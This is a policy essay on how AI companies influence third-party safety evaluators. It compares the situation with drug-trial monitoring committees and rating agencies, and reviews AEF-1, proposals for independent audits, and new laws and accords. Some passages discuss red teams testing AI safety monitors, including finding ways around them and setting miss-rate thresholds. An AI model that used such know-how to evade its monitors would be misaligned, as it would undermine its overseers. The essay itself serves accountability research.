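A monitoring committee's work normally ends with the trial, and the sponsor often has a large influence on what is published. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes Jeffrey Lisse, the first author of an article on another Vioxx trial, as saying that Merck designed, paid for and ran the trial. Merck also wrote the first draft of the article, then sent it to him to edit. The published article omitted some of the deaths. Lisse said he had relied on the heart data Merck gave him.

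In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (2006), Gøtzsche and colleagues compared the protocols, or detailed plans, of 44 company-initiated trials that a Danish ethics committee had approved in 1994 and 1995 with the articles that followed. In 16 trials the sponsor had access to the accumulating data, for example through a place on the monitoring committee, but only one of the articles disclosed this. In another 16 the sponsor could stop the trial at any time for any reason. The sponsor could therefore have influenced 32 of the 44 trials (73%) while they were under way.

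Forty of the protocols restricted what the researchers could publish. In half of the trials, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the article, or both. None of the articles mentioned the restrictions. A sample of protocols from 2004 contained similar restrictions.

These figures show what sponsors were entitled to do, not how often they did it. A sponsor with the right to approve an article may have used it only to correct spelling. The trials were also few, old, and from one part of Denmark. The strongest part of the study is its comparison of protocols with articles, which shows that readers had no way of knowing about the sponsors' rights. Readers of AI evaluations are better informed than those readers were when evaluators can disclose that a company redacted their report.

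The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) examined whether company funding is associated with better results. It combined 75 papers, each comparing company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies.

| What they compared | Ratio, industry to other funding | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment worked | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 | 2,923 |
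| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 587 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 4,583 |

If 60% of independently funded studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 80% of company-funded studies did. The result on harms is too uncertain to tell whether funding makes a difference, and harms are the closest equivalent to the dangers that AI evaluators look for.

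Companies may fund trials of drugs that are more likely to work, compare their drug with a weak treatment, or leave bad results unpublished. Lundh and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They did check for common flaws in how researchers carried out the studies. Company-funded studies were no worse on most counts and better at keeping participants and doctors unaware of who got which treatment, so poorly conducted research is not a good explanation for the difference.

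One of their findings is close to a direct measure of softening. In six papers that compared studies' conclusions with their results, the two agreed less often when a company had paid for the study (a ratio of 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.98). This is hard to explain by companies choosing promising drugs to test, because a better drug would improve the results as much as the conclusions. But six papers is a small number, and judging whether a conclusion fits its results takes some interpretation.

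### What the sponsor still controls

The FDA concedes that monitoring committees "are rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor". The sponsor generally picks the members, tells them what to do and pays them. It can leave a strict member off its next committee, as a bond issuer can avoid a strict rating agency. The pressure is probably weaker than in credit rating, since most members have other jobs and would not miss the fee much. But a consulting contract with the sponsor can be worth far more than the fee, and the one held by the chair of the VIGOR trial's committee probably was.

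The committee also only advises, and the 2024 draft states that the sponsor makes the final decision on whether to stop a trial. A sponsor that ignores a warning takes a considerable risk, because the FDA can read the minutes later, and injured patients' lawyers may too. If a recommendation concerns serious, unexpected side effects, the sponsor must also investigate and report to the FDA if it concludes that the drug may have caused them. For lesser side effects, the FDA asks sponsors to report the committee's advice but does not require it.

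Members of a monitoring committee generally have to keep the results confidential while the trial runs, so they cannot easily take a dispute with the sponsor to the public. The AstraZeneca committee's complaint became public because NIAID issued a statement and somebody leaked the committee's letter. In a trial with no government partner, the company might have been the only one to receive that letter.

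No experiment like the one in Gujarat seems to have measured how much difference these committees make. The case for them rests on reasoning and on examples, though some examples count against them.

### Why a heart attack is easier to monitor

Much of this system works because the people who run a trial decide in advance what to count. VIGOR's organisers defined a serious stomach problem before the first patient took a pill. A separate panel that does not know which treatment each patient received often decides whether an event meets the definition. The committee then has two counts to compare.

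The committee can use a stopping boundary to decide that 79 cases against 41 is too many only because the cases are roughly equivalent and random assignment made the two groups alike at the start. When an AI red team finds three ways around a monitor, there is often no comparison group, and the third may matter more than the other two together. The testers usually change their methods as they learn, which makes them better at finding weaknesses but harder to hold to a fixed rule. METR's estimate of how far Anthropic's progress had accelerated depended heavily on analytical choices. In a drug trial, the analysis plan would have settled most of those choices before anyone saw the data, and readers could have checked whether the analysts followed it.

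It is also hard to keep an AI company blind to the results of an evaluation. A drug company cannot tell how a trial is going without the list of which patients received which treatment, and the statistician can withhold that list. An AI company has the model and can usually run a similar test at any time. It may know the result before the evaluator starts, and can change the model, the safeguards or the scope of the evaluation in response. The sponsor of a trial does not see the closed report, but an AI company sees the whole evaluation, and redactions hide parts of it only from the public.

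Drugs also stay the same throughout a trial, whereas AI models seldom go that long without changing. The pill tested in VIGOR was the same in the last month as in the first, so evidence about it could accumulate for as long as the trial lasted.

The conflict rules, the charter, the written recommendations and the minutes that a regulator can later demand can all be used without a control group or a countable outcome. Some AI tests come close to having both. For example, an evaluator can decide how many misses are too many, then run the same 40 attacks against an old monitor and a new one. A committee could read those results much as it reads a table of heart attacks in a trial.

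## Which safeguards fit AI evaluation, and which are in place?

Evaluators face several kinds of pressure, and few safeguards address more than one or two of them. A fixed fee doesn't reduce the influence of a job offer, and the right to publish is little use to an evaluator who never saw the relevant logs. In Gujarat, researchers therefore changed who chose, paid and checked the pollution auditors, all in the same reform. AI companies and lawmakers have introduced parts of several safeguards, but the assessed company still chooses its evaluator under nearly every current arrangement.

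| Safeguard | Pressure it addresses | Evidence from other fields | Main obstacle in AI | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding and assignment by a third party | A company can drop a harsh evaluator | Strong, when combined with back-checks (pollution audits) | Few evaluators to assign, and the company still controls entry | Mostly proposals |
| Guaranteed access | A company can refuse entry after a harsh report | Weak: rating agencies hardly used a right to data that came without a fee | Trade secrets and security | Company promises, and draft EU rules for official evaluations |
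| Publication rights | A company can block, cut or delay a report | Moderate: drug companies often held such powers, but nobody has measured the effect of removing them | Much of the best evidence is confidential | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but can redact them |
| Methods and thresholds fixed in advance | Either side can redefine failure after seeing the results | Good statistical reasons and long use in drug trials | Testers need to adapt as they learn | Patchy, and companies mostly set their own thresholds |
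| Cooling-off periods | An evaluator may hope for a job at the company | Mixed: credit analysts favoured future employers, but job prospects also made them more accurate | Few qualified people | Proposals |
| Direct line to the board or a regulator | Managers can bury a finding | A few cases, such as AstraZeneca's vaccine trial | The board belongs to the company, and few regulators can act | Partly in place at OpenAI, and promised in the White House Accord |
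| Protection from retaliation | Evaluators and staff fear lawsuits, dismissal or lost work | Little measured evidence | A company can quietly decline to renew an agreement | California protects some staff, while outsiders rely on their contracts |
| Repeat evaluation by a second team | An evaluator can omit or invent results unnoticed | Strong, when combined with outside assignment (pollution audits) | Models change, and the second team may simply be more skilled | Rare |
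| "Insufficient evidence" as a reportable result | An evaluator with poor access may feel obliged to reassure | Standard practice in accounting | A company may prefer it to a bad result | Some evaluators do this, but no rule settles what follows |

### Why the safeguards need each other

In the earlier invented example, softening a report earned an evaluator $600,000 on average and stopped being profitable once the chance of getting caught reached 12%. Suppose a second team repeats one assessment in five and notices a softened finding 60% of the time. The chance of getting caught is then 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, which is just enough to remove the profit. If an outside body also assigns some of the work, so that a harsh report costs the evaluator half as much future business, softening stops being profitable at 6%, and the second team provides twice the chance of detection needed.

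Several groups want to stop AI companies from controlling their evaluators' pay. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies pay into a common fund, so that no single company could punish an evaluator by withholding a fee. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together to provide the first money. But the Forum is the companies' own industry body, so the companies could still collectively favour lenient evaluators unless someone else ran the fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution to handle accreditation and funding.

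METR already refuses company fees, so guaranteed access would help it more than pooled funding would. A commercial evaluator may benefit more from pooled funding, since rating agencies hardly ever used their right to data when doing so earned them no fee.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as failure

An evaluator and a company can agree before testing that a monitor fails if it misses more than 10% of attacks. They also need to agree how many attacks to run, because the company can shorten the test to give a monitor that should fail a better chance of passing, even if the threshold stays the same. A monitor that really misses 20% of attacks has about an 8% chance of passing a test of 40 attacks, where it can miss at most four, and about a 38% chance of passing a test of ten, where it can miss at most one.

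A good red team cannot plan all its attacks in advance, because it learns from the first ones. It could run a fixed set of attacks to judge against the pass mark, then spend the remaining time exploring and report those results separately. Deciding who should set the pass mark is harder. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, recommends that auditors define their own criteria instead of only checking against those the company has chosen.

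Sometimes an evaluation is inconclusive. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, promises to state in its public report when it had too little access to assess a model properly. Readers then know that the lack of an alarming result does not mean the model is safe.

A company that expects to fail would rather have its evaluator report "insufficient evidence" than "unsafe", and it can get that result by withholding data. A report of "insufficient evidence" therefore needs to have a consequence. Accountants can refuse to give an opinion on a company's accounts when they lack evidence, and American regulators generally do not accept a listed company's accounts without an opinion. Withholding records is therefore a poor way for a listed company to avoid a bad audit. No AI company has to keep a model off the market because its evaluator had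 too little evidence.

### What AEF-1 asks for

The AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, one of the evaluators now working with OpenAI, founded the forum and chairs it.

Adan and colleagues summarise the main conditions. The evaluator must be able to ask its own questions and, ideally, examine the model's inner workings. It needs enough computing power to revise its tests as it goes, and enough time to be thorough. It must also control the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.

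Other parts of the standard cover conflicts of interest, openness about methods, and sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it meets them. It discloses whether the developer paid, and refuses any funding that depends on the results. Developers see a draft and can identify confidential business information for removal, but have no authority to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions private, so that it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on questions the developer might have seen.

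AEF-1 comes with a checklist that evaluators fill in themselves. METR completed one for its Frontier Risk Report, even though that assessment allowed companies to withdraw without public notice. A completed checklist therefore describes the conditions of an assessment but doesn't certify that the evaluator was independent.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman argues that the checklist misses ties that ordinary conflict-of-interest policies would catch. He notes that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, compared with about one page for the policy of the main committee of medical journal editors, and that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI. It does not seem to draw on the decades of research on conflicts of interest in medicine.

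His objection about jobs is easy to accept, because the checklist's question about simultaneous employment doesn't cover recent jobs or pending offers. A question about jobs in the past four years and any current job talks would cover most of these cases. It would add little burden, since disclosing a tie does not exclude anyone from the work. AEF-1 does also have a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, and METR did disclose its team member's job talks.

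AEF-1 forbids the assessed company from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a rival from doing so. The evaluator would only have to disclose a rival's shareholding. Bak-Coleman points to a stricter rule for American heart-disease guidelines, under which an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, a similar rule would let Goodfire supply measurements of OpenAI's models, but people without ties to Anthropic would draw the conclusions.

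He also argues that AEF-1 cannot address evaluators' hope of future access. He imagines an evaluator who worries that anything less than a glowing report will lose him both a job at the company and his next invitation to assess it. This is the most serious of the three objections, and better disclosure would not resolve it. Nearly every evaluator wants to return, so nearly every report would include the same disclosure, and readers would learn nothing from it. Only changing who grants access, or guaranteeing a term that the company cannot cut short, would remove the incentive.

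People involved in the forum's work had sent Bak-Coleman the AEF-1 standard as a reply of sorts after his first post questioned whether the forum's members were independent. The forum had also gone further in a September open letter on evaluators who work inside companies.

### Four plans for outside scrutiny

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, attracted more than 100 signatures at first, including those of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Under its five conditions:

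- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control.
- Companies should host several evaluation organisations and let them disagree in public.
- Evaluators should be able to publish, with only limited redactions, and to contact the board directly.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

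The letter partly answers Bak-Coleman's objection about rivals, since it opposes any frontier AI company owning or controlling embedded evaluators. It also calls for funding that continues after a harsh report. It does not specifically require a company to let a critic back in, though one could read the ban on retaliation that way.

Existing arrangements fail to meet several of the letter's standards. The letter rules out evaluators with "other significant commercial business" with the companies, which seems to exclude Accenture, a large customer and partner of Anthropic. It also calls for candid, one-to-one conversations with staff, but Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees outside an agreed list. However, the letter allows redactions that protect critical intellectual property, so Anthropic could probably have used it to defend many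 of its cuts to METR's autumn assessment.

Charnock and colleagues propose a procedure based on similar principles. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would have to give them reasons for refusing any request for information. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as a last resort, to a government body. The requirement to respond publicly is a useful addition, because a company can otherwise make a blunt report ineffective by ignoring it.

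Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for a future profession of AI auditors. They want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between companies and auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels, depending on how much the auditor had to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Nobody yet knows how to reach level 4, at which the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

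A grade of this kind would make one form of softening harder, because readers of a favourable level 1 report would know that the auditor had relied heavily on the company's own information. A press release that left out the level would look evasive.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026), by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, sets out the fourth plan. Licensed bodies of experts, called independent verification organisations, would check whether AI systems meet set criteria. A separate institution would decide which organisations qualify and keep checking them. Kalkar and colleagues also want to keep funders separate from evaluators, without putting the cost on taxpayers.

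Kalkar and colleagues disagree with Brundage and colleagues about what an evaluator should judge. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should examine the whole company, because harm can come from a model it uses only internally or from how it makes decisions. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular version of a system in a particular use, and would not let it count as approval of the developer. A narrow finding is easier for someone else to check and harder to inflate into a general endorsement. But narrow, favourable findings about products would have revealed nothing about the internal testing that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

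Kalkar and colleagues are also wary of embedding evaluators in companies, which they see as an early sign that companies are shaping evaluation to suit themselves. Charnock and colleagues think many internal risks are hard to examine in any other way. The two positions are partly compatible, since an evaluator could work inside the company while a public body chose, paid and licensed it. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, also signed the forum's letter, which treats embedded evaluation as an addition to wider scrutiny.

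All four plans come partly from people who would gain work or influence if companies adopted them. For example, staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. This is more of a reason to look closely at provisions that create demand for evaluators than at provisions that restrict evaluators, such as cooling-off periods.

### Who chooses the auditor

By October 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The rules adopted so far differ in how firmly they bind companies, but most let companies choose their own auditors.

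| Rule | Legal force | What the company must do | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, but a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its most capable models, with some exceptions | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Hire a third party every year to audit its compliance | The company |
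| California SB 813 | Binding on the designation of verifiers | Nothing: using a verifier is optional | The company, if it wants one |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Have an external auditor or evaluator check whether its safety controls work | The company |

The EU Code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. One exception covers companies that search for suitable evaluators and find none. This is sensible while experts are scarce, but it gives companies some reason not to search hard. Much also depends on who counts as qualified and independent. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on this question, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

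The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which means the company doesn't choose the evaluator. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, draft rules from this spring would give these evaluators access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the computers that run it, and everything the company's own employees can see. Of the measures considered here, this comes closest to combining outside assignment with guaranteed access, but it depends on the Commission choosing to use the power.

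In Illinois, large developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the part of SB 315 that requires them to publish a safety framework. This audit is narrower than a test of a model, because the auditor might confirm that a company has described how it uses outside experts without finding out whether those experts missed something.

California's law creates an official list of verifiers, who have to show the state their expertise, independence and documented methods. Connecticut has gone slightly further with a pilot programme in which the state selects up to five verifiers to assess AI systems against its own standards. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. A licence can keep out incompetent evaluators, but it may not stop developers from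 choosing lenient ones. Issuers still picked the more generous credit rating agencies even though those agencies had to register with a regulator.

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The last layer could let auditors report directly to the board, as the forum requests in its letter. The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

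On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for a "nonbinding accord" (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026, quoting Semafor). The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December. The dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Companies will therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards for the controls those auditors will examine. This gives an auditor little basis for objecting if the company later proposes an easy standard.

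The Accord also leaves open who may do the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define a qualified assessor or independence, or specify how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from a rule requiring accredited assessors, but the criticism is correct. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that helped design its controls. OpenAI might argue that its existing pilots with Apollo and Transluce already satisfy the Accord, although Apollo has complained about how little its pilot covers.

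A weak audit can be worse than none if it makes customers and officials less careful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### What the safeguards would cost

Giving outside evaluators access creates security risks. Six METR employees add little to the number of people who already handle Anthropic's secrets, but METR also works with OpenAI, so one organisation learns things that each company wants to keep from the other. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off the premises. They also suggest cooling-off periods, here to protect trade secrets rather than the evaluator's judgement. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has matched types of access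 to types of security risk and proposed common access tiers, in a Google-supported project.

Some of these precautions weaken the evaluation. An engineer is unlikely to admit that a test was a sham with a company escort in the room. A company worried about theft could supervise evaluators' use of its computers without sitting in on their interviews.

The shortage of experts limits several safeguards. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. Repeating work of that size twice a year at six companies would take about 330 person-weeks, or roughly seven people working all year. That assessment covered only one question, how much AI was speeding up research. Ten questions of similar difficulty would need about 70 people, plus more for second teams. The AI industry could easily pay for them, but its companies also want to hire the same people.

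Strict cooling-off rules could make the shortage worse. If assessing a company meant being barred from working there for two years, some good researchers would take a job at the company instead. Kempf proposes a ban for credit analysts that covers only companies they have recently rated. A ban like that would deter fewer people in AI evaluation too, as would a rule that applies to the people who write an assessment's conclusions but not to every engineer who helped with it.

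Evaluation also takes time from other safety work, because the employees who can answer an evaluator's questions are often the ones who fix the problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated liaison at each company to reduce the burden. The pace of model updates is a bigger problem. If a company updates its model every month and an assessment takes eleven weeks, the findings will describe a model at least two versions old. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, with automated tests for whatever changes fastest. This would stop old findings from reassuring people indefinitely, but frequent expiry would require even more evaluators.

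Finally, safeguards against leniency can make evaluators too harsh, as the Dodd-Frank Act's penalties seem to have done with credit rating agencies. An auditor of auditors could repeat that mistake if it withdrew accreditation over missed dangers but never over false alarms. The forum's letter protects evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions, but an evaluator who honestly reports that a model is safe may also need protection from donors and colleagues who expected worse. The letter's other conditions include evaluators from different backgrounds and freedom to disagree in public, which would make evaluators less likely to all err in the same direction.

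Evaluators could also give probabilities for things that someone will soon check, such as whether a second team will get past a monitor within two weeks. A common scoring rule penalises the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An evaluator who believes the chance is 30% and reports 30% can expect a penalty of 0.21. Reporting 10% to please the company, or 50% to look tough, raises the expected penalty to 0.25. The rule cannot reward honesty about a catastrophe that may be years away, but over a few dozen forecasts it could reveal an evaluator who regularly leans towards reassurance or alarm.
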